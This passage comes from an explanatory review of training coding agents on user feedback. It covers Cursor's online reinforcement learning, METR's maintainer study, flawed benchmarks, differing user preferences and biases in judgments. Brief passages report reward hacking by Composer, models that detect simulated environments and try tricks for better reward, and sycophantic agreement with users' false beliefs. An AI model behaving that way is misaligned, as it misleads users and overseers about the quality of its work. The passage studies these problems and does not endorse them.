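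Some of the critic's gain may come from recognising which model did the work. It beat random choice by 15.9 points when it could choose between the models, but by only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus when it chose among four attempts by the same model. If one model is better on these tasks, a critic can gain by favouring that model's style. The rubric seems to make the scores more dependable across models, since a version of the critic trained on survival alone gained 7.0 points on Sonnet's attempts but lost 8.1 on Opus's.

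The researchers also tried accepting the first attempt that the critic scored above 0.5, instead of waiting for all eight. They report that this beat random choice by 17.7 points with an average of only 1.35 attempts per task. This is hard to reconcile with the critic's AUC of 0.62 on the same benchmark. With so few retries, the critic must have accepted most first attempts, so it could reach that gain only if it spotted failures much better than an AUC of 0.62 would allow.

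### Training an agent on the critic's choices

Wang and colleagues used their critic to pick training examples from real use, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. They then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to imitate those examples. For comparison, they made two other sets of the same size, about 3,700 segments each, one of segments whose code had survived in full and one chosen at random.

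| Training examples | Tasks solved out of 500 |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 233 |
| Random segments | 231 |
| Segments the critic scored highest | 239 |
| Segments whose code survived in full | 252 |

The model trained on the critic's selection solved six more tasks than the original model and eight more than the model trained on the random sample. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the critic's choices improve training. The 19-task gain from training on surviving code is more promising, but it comes from one training run per set, and the researchers don't report which tasks each model solved. If the gain is real, the code users kept provided the best examples, and the critic's predictions were only a partial substitute. Surviving code is scarce, though, while the critic can score every segment.

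## Training on live user reactions

The critics and reward models described so far learned from stored runs. A company with a popular product can also train on reactions as they come in, and Cursor has published the most detail about how it does this. The training is a loop:

1. The company serves one version of its model to users.
2. The product records how users react, for example by accepting a suggestion or sending a complaint.
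3. Software converts the reactions into rewards.
4. The training procedure adjusts the model so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.
5. The company runs the new version on test suites, in case it has become worse in some unexpected way.
6. If the results are good, the company deploys the new version and the loop starts again.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor first used this loop for Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit as they type and handles over 400 million requests a day. The user presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes nobody could guess what the user will do next, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

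One solution is a separate filter. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, recount, GitHub Copilot had one in 2022 that computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language, and hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is:

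0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward for showing the suggestion is therefore positive only if users are more than 25% likely to accept it. The average is 0.15 when the chance of acceptance is 40% and −0.15 when it is 10%, in which case training makes the model less likely to show that suggestion again. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

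The same reasoning works for any gain g from success and loss l from failure, if doing nothing earns 0. Acting pays when pg is greater than (1 − p)l, which means:

p > l / (g + l)

Only the ratio of the two rewards affects the threshold, so rewards of 3 and −1 also give 25%. If the reward were 1 for a successful database change and −9 for a harmful one, an agent should make the change only when it is more than 90% likely to succeed. Developers set this threshold when they choose the rewards, even if they never calculate it.

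The formula needs a correction for agents, because a user who asked for a fix loses something if the agent does nothing. If doing nothing carries a penalty of c, the threshold falls to (l − c)/(g + l). With Tab's values and a penalty of 0.1, the threshold would be 15%.

The Tab model trained this way makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate is 28% higher. A model can raise its accept rate just by withholding every doubtful suggestion, but here users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old accept rate was 25% (an invented figure), rejected suggestions fell from 75 to about 54 for every 100 that the old model showed. Jackson and colleagues don't report how long the accepted suggestions were or whether users kept the code.

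### Fresh data and large batches

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, which estimates how to change the model to raise its average reward:

direction of improvement = average over the model's own actions of (reward × the change that would make that action more probable)

Training makes the model more likely to make suggestions like those users accepted and less likely to make suggestions like those they rejected. The update formula is valid only if the data is on-policy, meaning that the suggestions came from the version of the model being trained. After an update, the stored reactions are to suggestions from the previous version, so they are no longer on-policy.

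Suppose an agent writes long comments in half of its edits, users dislike them, and one update reduces the share to a tenth of edits. A second update on the same user reactions would still respond to the old rate, and could remove short, useful comments too before any user had reacted to the new version. Cursor therefore tries to shorten the time it takes to deploy a version and collect the data for the next update, which is 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab.

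The rewards are also noisy. If the true accept rate is 25%, the rate measured over 1,000 suggestions has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, large enough to hide an improvement of half a point. Over a million suggestions, the standard error falls to about 0.04 points. Reactions to an agent are probably noisier still, since they also depend on the difficulty of the task and the user's patience.

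Group comparisons, as in GSPO, remove some of this noise, but they need several runs of the same request, and a live user sends a request once and sees only one run. A mediocre run on an easy request can therefore get a higher reward than a good run on a hard one, and only a large batch averages out this difference.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an open attempt to reproduce Tab's loop, gave up group comparisons for the same reason. The team didn't have enough live users, so a model judge scored the suggestions instead. Training raised the judge's average test score for a small model from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but that doesn't show that people would accept more suggestions.

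### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described a similar loop for Composer, the model Cursor built for its coding agent. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the model. The new version then has to pass tests that include CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's own engineers' sessions. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

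Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test and reported three changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits persist in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, and an A/B test on real sessions is a better check than the training score alone. But these are the company's own figures, published without confidence intervals, baselines or the number of users. It is also unclear whether the first two are relative changes or percentage points. If 80% of edits persisted before, a relative gain of 2.28% would raise that to 81.8%, and a gain of 2.28 points would raise it to 82.3%.

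A bigger problem is that the first two measures are close to what the training rewards. Cursor hasn't published Composer's full reward, but it comes from users' responses and depends partly on the edits. A model usually improves on whatever it is trained to maximise, so useful evidence would be an improvement in something the training doesn't reward. Edits might persist because the agent made smaller and safer ones, and complaints might fall because users waited less. Composer had also found two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work, and Cursor had to close them off.

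Cursor has a more independent measure, CursorBench, which covers correctness and code quality. But Jackson and colleagues mention it only as a check for regressions and don't give the two versions' scores. The evidence would be more convincing if programmers reviewed code from both versions without knowing which was which, or if Cursor counted the bugs that turned up weeks later.

Bugs that turn up late are a particular problem when a model is retrained often on user feedback. Composer usually gets a user's feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a developer accepts run A's in-memory flag on Friday evening and the complaints about duplicate emails arrive on Monday morning, Cursor could have trained about a dozen new versions in between, and it would have counted the flag as a success when training at least one of them.

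Cursor also uses such measures to compare versions of its harness, as Heule and Katz explain in *Continually improving our agent harness*. In one test, a more expensive model for summarising long conversations made almost no difference to quality, so the company dropped the idea. The measures are probably more trustworthy for these comparisons than for training, because no training procedure has optimised the harness against them.

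### Feedback at one point in a long run

Credit assignment, or working out which steps in a run led to its reward, gets harder as runs get longer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes training runs of hundreds of thousands of tokens with a reward computed over the whole run. If an agent makes 300 tool calls, one of them to a tool that doesn't exist, and still fixes the bug, the good reward applies to the failed call too.

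Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* deals with a similar problem in simulated training by ending the run and giving it zero reward at the first malformed or duplicate tool call. A live product could hardly do that, because its users want the agent to recover and finish the job.

Composer 2.5's training adds what Cursor calls targeted textual feedback:

1. Pick a message in the run where the model could have done better, and write a short hint. For the missing tool, the hint is a reminder with a list of the available tools.
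2. Insert the hint just before that message and compute the probabilities the model now gives to each possible continuation. The model with the hint is the "teacher".
3. Compute the same probabilities without the hint. The model without it is the "student".
4. Adjust the model so that the student's probabilities move towards the teacher's, for that message only.

In an invented example, the model has a 60% chance of calling the missing tool without the hint and a 2% chance with it. Training lowers the 60% towards 2%, so the model should eventually avoid the mistake without the hint. The reward for the whole run still applies. This method doesn't need to run the task again, unlike the one that estimates each step's value from repeated restarts.

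The method requires knowing which message to correct and what the hint should be. That is easy when the model calls a missing tool, because the error message identifies the mistake, but Run A's flag produces no such message. The method also depends on the model doing better once it has the hint.

Cursor applied the method to behaviour ranging from coding style to communication. It doesn't say whether any hints came from users' complaints, and it reports no comparison of results with and without the method. A complaint such as "you edited the wrong file" could in principle become a hint, which would make better use of the complaint than a single low reward for the whole run.

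### Accounts from other companies

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team trained on users' reactions from stored conversations, without a live loop. The data came from 125,528 conversations with engineers at its company, and a model judge labelled the engineers' reactions. Excluding the opening task descriptions, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

The neutral share is large partly because the Qwen Team told its judge to prefer "neutral" when a reaction was ambiguous. The team notes that satisfied users typically just move on to their next requirement. Heule and Katz treat moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success. Two companies could therefore assign quite different rewards to the same conversation.

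The Qwen Team's main method, Span-KTO, resembles DPO but doesn't need pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. It scores each stretch of agent output by summing the log-probability ratios that DPO also uses. Relative to a running average, training raises the scores of stretches that users liked and lowers those of stretches they disliked. The model learns to imitate neutral stretches.

Compared with imitating everything, this raised the success rate from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal benchmark. Unlike Cursor's figures, these measure something other than the reactions used in training, but they don't show whether users were happier. The team compared each method's best checkpoint, which can inflate the results.

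In a separate experiment, leaving everything users had criticised out of the training data lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, which suggests that models can still learn a lot from criticised work.

When a user rejects a suggestion, the model doesn't learn what it should have suggested. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) instead uses the code that developers at Tencent Cloud eventually wrote. Once the user has finished editing the place where the suggestion appeared, the system takes the code there, uses a language model to trim it to a reasonable length for a suggestion, and trains the completion model to produce it. The accept rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The method gives the model a complete answer to learn from, but it assumes that the user's final code is right. If the developer of the web shop had written the in-memory flag by hand, the model would have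 learned it as the correct solution.

Augment Code's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024) makes a larger claim with less evidence. Augment trained a reward model on how developers edit code, and reports that using it improved code completion as much as doubling the size of the model would. It also compares the gain to that from ten times more fine-tuning data, although the chart's caption gives the figure as twice as much training data. The chart shows accuracy on an internal benchmark, and Augment reports no results from users. The training data came from its own developers' work and from open-source contributions by people who opted in, not from customers' proprietary code.

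Training without live user reactions can also raise acceptance. Snowflake, a data company, used rewards from a model judge to train a model that completes database queries. Users' acceptance rate rose from 17.80% to 26.35%, even though the new model made 20% more suggestions. The company compared two different weeks, and the new model was also much faster, which may explain part of the gain. Still, the increase is in the same range as those from Tab and *Echo*.

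### Real users and simulated ones

Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that these can reproduce a user's computer well, but that the user is much harder to model. The real owner of the web shop will complain about duplicate emails when customers do, but a simulated owner would complain only if whoever built the simulation had thought of restarts.

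Models may also behave differently in a simulation. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, said in the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Live training avoids the mismatch between simulation and real use. It could also adapt a model to one organisation's way of working, which Cursor is exploring.

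But simulation has practical advantages. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided infrastructure for Composer's training, pointed out in the same podcast that a simulation can make 16 or even 128 attempts at one task, and a bad attempt wastes only computing time. In live training, a user has to put up with the bad attempt. Live training also leaves expensive processors idle, because the next update has to wait for reactions to the newest version.

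The model also has to be good before live training can start, since people won't use a bad agent and there will be no reactions to train on. Cursor therefore teaches Composer reasoning and tool use in simulation first, then refines it on live reactions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes matching training closely to actual use as one of the project's main lessons, and much of that match comes from making the simulations realistic.

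Live traffic also comes disproportionately from heavy users. Cursor found that the most engaged 10% of its users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. Unless Cursor corrects for this, a model trained on its traffic may learn mostly what those users like.

### Fewer reactions to longer tasks

The loop works best when users react often. Someone who responds to the agent every ten minutes provides 18 reactions in three hours, while someone who gives it a three-hour task provides one. With the same number of tasks running at once, Cursor would need 18 times as long to collect the same number of reactions from three-hour tasks. If it didn't extend the collection period, the random error in the average reward would be about four times as large.

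Long tasks also conflict with the need for fresh data. A task that takes eight hours outlasts a five-hour cycle, so by the time the user reacts, Cursor may have replaced the version that started the work. Cassano said that Cursor had been shortening the cycle to make training more stable, but would eventually have to lengthen it again as tasks got longer.

Jackson and colleagues expect the rarer feedback to be clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That may be true when the result clearly works or fails. But users will probably have read a smaller share of a long run, and the training procedure has to divide one reaction among many more steps. Targeted hints could help with the second problem if someone can identify the bad step.

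## What preferences capture that tests miss

Users' reactions are noisy and slow to collect, whereas tests are easy to run, so training on preferences is worthwhile only if people's judgments contain information about good work that test results lack. Specifically, among changes with the same test result, such as several that all pass, the ones people prefer must be better more often than chance would predict. This can be true even if people make many mistakes and tests are the better guide overall.

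"Better" can mean several things. In each of the invented cases below, an agent has stopped the web shop's duplicate emails and every test passes, but the work still falls short.

| Quality | Meaning | How a passing change can lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | Other programmers can understand the code and change it safely | The agent copied the same check into six files |
| Fit with the codebase | The code follows the project's conventions and reuses what is there | The agent added a second database library |
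| Scope | The change contains what the request needs and no more | The agent also redesigned the checkout page |
| Communication | The user can tell what the agent did and what remains open | The report doesn't mention the new database table |
| Effort saved | The user spends less time than the work would otherwise take | The developer needs two hours to review a one-hour fix |

### Maintainers against the tests

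The most direct evidence comes from a study that METR published in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real open-source projects. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 pull requests that agents had written for 95 of these tasks. The agents ran on five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether to accept each pull request or request changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written it.

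Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. They accepted only about 68% of these. On average they rated them as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over details. To correct for the inconsistency, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets a corrected rate of 50%.

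After this correction, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that the maintainers would have merged their work on about 23%, or 33% after correction. The maintainers would therefore have merged about 39% of the changes that passed, or 58% after correction. METR says that roughly half of the passing changes would not be merged, which slightly rounds up the corrected figure of 42%.

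The correction is approximate because it treats every rejection of a merged human change as noise, although a project's standards may have risen since the merge. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would raise the 68% and exaggerate the gap. Other parts of the design helped the agents, since METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

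METR's main caveat is that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can usually revise their code after feedback. The study therefore doesn't show that agents can't write mergeable code, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The results may also be out of date. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, pointed out that such a gap can close quickly when capabilities double every few months.

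### Reasons for rejection

METR sorted the maintainers' main reasons into three kinds:

- Code quality: the code was wordy, badly styled or contrary to the project's standards.
- Damage to other code: the change solved the problem but broke something else.
- Core functionality: the change didn't solve the problem, or contained bugs.

Only the code-quality rejections clearly concern qualities that tests don't measure. The other two kinds involve faults that a fuller set of tests could have caught, and The Decoder notes that functional errors made up a meaningful part of the rejections. The maintainers' judgments therefore added information partly because the tests were incomplete.

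The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional errors among its passing changes. With Claude Opus 4, more of the changes that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. Most of these differences don't show up in test scores.

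A rejection on GitHub is harder to interpret than one in METR's study, because nobody pays the reviewers to look at every change. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by agents and found an observable failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, and the rest had too little evidence to determine the cause. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejections and found that reviewers had most often abandoned the pull request (38%). Problems with the code accounted for 22%, and unwanted or excessive features, the category closest to scope, for 4%. Scope may matter more than that figure suggests, since reviewers often give no reason. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback in 67.9% of 654 rejected pull requests.

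### Preferences that a program can check

Automatic checks can cover some of what people want from code. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains 30 instructions on matters such as style, documentation and error handling, each with a program that checks whether the code complies. In its simplest example, a user asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers with a loop. A recursive version passes the functional tests but violates the instruction.

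The researchers then compared models' scores with human votes on coding answers in LMArena. A combination of functional correctness and instruction following matched the votes better than either did alone. This supports the claim that people judge more than whether code works. However, the votes concern chat answers, and a match between model rankings doesn't show why people voted as they did.

Automatic checks can't fully replace people's judgments, because somebody has to know a requirement before writing a check for it. For example, a program that counts the branches in a function can't easily tell whether the function belongs in the project. Adding five instructions that could be checked automatically also lowered the models' functional scores by about 6% on average, and even the best model satisfied all five on fewer than half of the tasks.

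### User ratings and seven benchmarks

METR's maintainers judged finished code. In the PULSE study, OpenHands users rated the agent after each segment of a session, so their ratings could also reflect communication and effort saved. Chen and colleagues matched seven types of task in these sessions to seven benchmarks and compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4 on both. GPT-5 did better on six of the benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the task types. Benchmark results and user ratings disagreed most on writing code from scratch, where GPT-5's benchmark result was 19.0% better but its user ratings were 17.9% worse.

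The paper reports the correlation between benchmark differences and rating differences as −0.18 in its table and −0.11 in its text. The discrepancy hardly matters, because with seven pairs of numbers a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 in either direction to be statistically significant. For the same reason, the 0.66 correlation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't establish that benchmarks and users agree.

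There are also few ratings for each type of task. Even with 35 ratings per model, and assuming a standard deviation of one star, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 6%. Three of the four results in Claude's favour lie between 4.6% and 7.8%, so chance could explain them. The overall preference for Claude Sonnet 4 is more convincing because it is based on more data.

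The reason users preferred it is less clear. They sent GPT-5 an average of 13.5 messages per session, compared with 19.2 for the preferred model, and 45% of GPT-5 sessions included a code push to the shared repository, compared with 61%. Chen and colleagues think users gave up on GPT-5 earlier. But users' messages to GPT-5 contained fewer signs of misunderstanding and unfinished work. Either GPT-5 made fewer of these mistakes and users disliked something else, or users left before complaining about them. METR's finding on GPT-5's code quality fits the lower ratings, although METR compared GPT-5 with different Claude models.

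Benchmarks also leave out much of what users ask for. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 sessions in JetBrains programming tools. In sessions with at least three user messages, bug fixes and new features made up about 45% of messages, compared with 93.8% of tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The other messages included requests to explain code, plan a change or review one. Slinko, Golubev and Titov point out that nobody yet knows how to check a plan or a code review automatically, so a person's judgment may be the only signal for this work. A difference in tasks could also help explain why Copilot Arena's rankings barely correlated with static benchmarks, and why critics trained only on benchmark runs couldn't predict which code real users would keep.

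### High ratings for failed tasks

People sometimes like a run that fails. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired a coding agent with a model that keeps notes on each user's goals and habits, tested it on 500 tasks with deliberately vague instructions, and compared satisfaction with test results. The two mostly agreed (correlation 0.74), but the paper appears to report that 21.5% of this agent's failed runs still earned a satisfaction score of at least 3.5 out of 5, compared with 8.8% for the ordinary agent.

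GPT-5 played these users, following profiles that the researchers had drawn from real developers' sessions. The results therefore show what a language model rewards when it imitates a developer, and real developers might be less forgiving of an unfixed bug.

The researchers read 44 of these cases and concluded that the simulated users were rewarding the process and had not been misled about the result. The users valued a systematic investigation in 61% of the cases, and clear communication and visible progress in 39%. But one comment the researchers quote praises a "precise fix with minimal back-and-forth", even though the tests had failed. That simulated user may well have believed the fix worked.

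Judges can be right to give a failed run some credit. If an agent traces a duplicate-email bug to the retry code and then gets stuck, the developer has less left to do. Careful investigation is also likely to succeed more often on other tasks, so rewarding it can be better than rewarding a lucky guess. The credit is a mistake if the judge thinks the bug is gone, or takes a pleasant manner for competence. To tell justified credit from mistaken credit, researchers could collect a rating, reveal the test result and ask for the rating again. If the rating falls sharply, the judge had probably assumed that the fix worked.

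Training on satisfaction alone can favour an agent that solves fewer tasks. Suppose every success earns 4.5 stars. Agent X solves 60% of tasks and earns 2 stars for each failure, so it averages 3.5 stars. Agent Y solves only 50% but handles its failures agreeably enough to earn 4 stars for each, so it averages 4.25 and would be favoured. This conflict did not arise in *ToM-SWE*, where the agent with more well-liked failures also solved far more tasks. A developer can reduce the risk by scoring correctness and conduct separately, as the Qwen Team's rubric does.

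### Faults that people let through

Tests also catch faults that people miss. In Liu and colleagues' code-comparison experiment, groups of three developers often failed to identify the program that tests had shown to be correct. Tests can run thousands of cases after every edit, which no reviewer will do by hand.

Reviewers don't reliably insist on useful tests either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for performance problems. In most of the merged fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the fix had made any difference. The study detected no association between including a test and getting merged. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) also found largely similar merge rates for agents' pull requests with and without tests. An agent trained on merges would therefore learn little about testing its work.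 A repeatable measurement would be better evidence of a speedup than a reviewer's approval.

In METR's study, the maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change on only one of those tasks. The sample is small and METR didn't choose it at random, but it suggests that a failed test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one, because a failure points to a specific problem and a pass covers only the cases in the tests.

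### Tests that are wrong

Other benchmarks have less reliable tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described an audit of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Experienced software engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

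The faults fall into four kinds, which affect scores in different ways:

- Overly strict tests require details that the task never mentioned, and so reject correct solutions.
- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, and so accept incomplete solutions.
- Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

The best models' pass rate on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so at least ten percentage points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be incomplete solutions that the tests were too weak to reject, and a test-based reward would have treated them as complete.

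People had to judge the tests to find these faults, though AI agents did much of the searching. The engineers in the audit found low coverage, the most common problem, in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents found it in 4.1%. Preferences can therefore help correct a test-based reward if the judges have enough time to examine the task. The engineers also had the hidden tests and a reference solution, which the user of a coding agent doesn't have.

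### When users want different things

So far, "what people prefer" has meant one thing, but users disagree. Suppose 60% of users want terse code and 40% want code with full documentation, and each user always chooses their favourite. In the pooled comparisons, terse code wins 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a single gap in reward:

R(terse) − R(documented) = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

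That gap is small, but training under the drift penalty enlarges its effect through the factor exp(R/β). If the reference model writes both styles equally often and β is 0.1, terse code becomes exp(0.41/0.1), or about 60, times as likely as documented code. The agent then writes tersely about 98% of the time for everyone, including the minority who prefer documented code.

Varying the style at random wouldn't solve this. If the agent picked the terse style 60% of the time, it would match the user's preference in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, fewer than the 60% it would match by always writing tersely. It can do better only if it has information about which style the user prefers.

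The average also doesn't show how much each group cares. Terse code might save each of 60 users one minute, while the missing documentation makes each of the other 40 lose ten. Documented code would then be better by 400 − 60 = 340 minutes overall, but terse code would still be chosen more often if each user consistently picked the style that suited them. People who give more feedback also count for more, so an active 40% could easily become the majority in the data.

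Real projects seem to differ in this way. In METR's study, the corrected gap between tests and maintainers was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Different project standards could explain this, but so could the strictness of individual reviewers, since Sphinx and pytest each had only one. A commenter on *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, merges every pull request on a one-person project and deals with problems later, but expects that most of the same work would fail review in a large professional project.

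### Models for teams and for individual users

One solution is to tell the reward model who is judging. It can then score terse code higher for one team or user and documented code higher for another. Alternatively, the agent can keep one set of parameters and consult a profile of the user. In *ToM-SWE*, a partner model builds this profile by storing past sessions, summarising each one and combining the summaries. With Claude Sonnet 4, the agent solved 59.7% of the vague tasks with the partner model's help and 18.1% without it. Letting an agent search the old sessions itself helped less, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%.

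These gains depend on the simulated users, whose instructions left out details that the agent could recover from the history. Zhou and colleagues also had 17 professional developers use the system in their own work for three weeks. The developers accepted 74.1% of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12.1% after editing them. The trial had no comparison group, so it shows that developers found most suggestions acceptable, but not that the profiles improved their code.

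The main obstacle to training a separate reward model for each user is a lack of data. Few OpenHands raters rated more than one session, which is far too few to train a model. Learning which of two known styles a user prefers takes much less data. If a user picks their preferred style 80% of the time, the majority of three choices identifies it correctly about 90% of the time. It therefore seems more practical to train one shared model and adjust a few settings for each user. Several rules in *SWE-IF* have such settings, including the maximum line length and the documentation format, and a team can state these directly.

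Preferences about code should probably be learned per team rather than per user, because team members share the code, maintain one another's work, and together produce more feedback. The team's rules should usually override a developer's own taste in documentation. Preferences about communication are more personal, since one developer may welcome a question about the database that a colleague on the same project would resent. Some standards shouldn't vary at all, and an agent should report its work accurately even to a user who never complains about false reports.

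Personal models have drawbacks too. They require companies to keep records of how people work, and Zhou and colleagues recommend explicit consent and storage that users control. They can also reinforce a user's bad habits, such as skipping tests. Even a perfect model of the current team leaves out people who never rate a run, such as the customers who receive duplicate emails from the code, or the programmer who takes over the web shop next year and may need the documentation that today's team finds tedious.

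## Systematic biases in the judgments

When one user wants terse code and another wants full documentation, neither is making a mistake. Other differences between judgments do come from mistakes, so it helps to split a judgment into three parts:

judgment = what the run is worth to this judge + bias + noise

People's judgments differ partly because of taste, which is a real difference in what they want. Noise is error that varies from one judgment to the next, such as a misclick or a hurried reading, and it averages out over many judgments. Bias is error that leans the same way each time, so collecting more data doesn't remove it.

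Suppose a company compares two agents that do equally good work, but one writes longer reports, and judges choose it 54% of the time for that reason alone. After 100 votes, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the result looks like a tie. After 10,000 votes, the margin is about one point, and the company is confident that the wordier agent is better.

Researchers can separate noise, taste and bias by repeating a question. Noise is when the same judge chooses differently the second time. Taste is when two judges know all the relevant facts and stick to opposite choices. Bias is when a choice changes because the researcher altered something irrelevant, such as which run appears first.

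In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) had people other than the original users judge 30 pairs from each of three kinds of coding help. The majority agreed with the original user on 83% of code completions, 70% of chat answers and 67% of requested edits. Nobody asked the users again, so the reasons for the remaining disagreements are unknown.

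There is better evidence that some disagreement is a matter of taste. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, hired 73 experts to compare pairs of Python programs that solve the same problem. The programs differ in comments, readability, complexity (how time and memory grow with the input) or modularity (how far the code is split into separate functions). In one pair, one expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version and two preferred the sparse one. The researchers had told all three how the versions differed, so it is hard to call either choice an error. Complexity is less clearly a matter of taste, since a program that slows down sharply on large inputs is worse for anyone who has large inputs.

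Whether something counts as a bias also depends on what the judgment is supposed to measure.

| Influence | Legitimate when | A bias when |
|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | The reader wants that much explanation | Extra text makes the code seem more correct |
| Confident tone | The agent has checked its work and is right to be sure | Confidence replaces evidence of a check |
| Agreement with the user | The matter is the user's to decide, such as a name | The user is wrong about a fact |
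| Order of presentation | Never | One agent always gets the better position |
| Speed | Waiting costs the user time | The judgment is meant to grade the code |
| Visual polish | The user asked for an attractive page | Good looks hide a broken function |
| Known brand | Hardly ever, once the work is there to inspect | The name changes the verdict on identical code |
| Talkative users | The company wants to know what heavy users like | The company takes their votes for everyone's view |

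### Length, formatting and tone

Most of the evidence on length comes from chat. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a platform on which 12.4% of requests concern code. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of comparisons there, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Longer answers may have contained more useful material, so these win rates don't isolate length bias.

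People may want different things from an answer when it is about code. In a sample of 500 chat comparisons about code, Mittal and colleagues found that people preferred shorter explanations, whereas model judges preferred longer ones. A company that assumed its coding users were biased towards longer answers could therefore correct its data in the wrong direction. Preferences might differ again for an agent's final report, because a user who hasn't watched the run needs more explanation than one who asked a quick question.

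Arena used a language model to classify the tone of chat answers from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These figures are for cheerfulness in chat, which is different from confidence in a report on coding work. To measure the effect of run A's confident report in the duplicate-email example, researchers would have to show developers the same run with two reports that contain the same facts, one assured and one hedged.

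### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim even though it would otherwise have answered differently, from sycophantic praise, in which it flatters the user. If the shop's developer wrongly blamed the mail server for the duplicate emails, an agent could accept that diagnosis without a compliment, or call it insightful and then correct it.

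In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to debug two machine-learning programs, each with the help of a different chatbot. One chatbot confirmed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. With the corrective chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement. With the agreeable one they achieved 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

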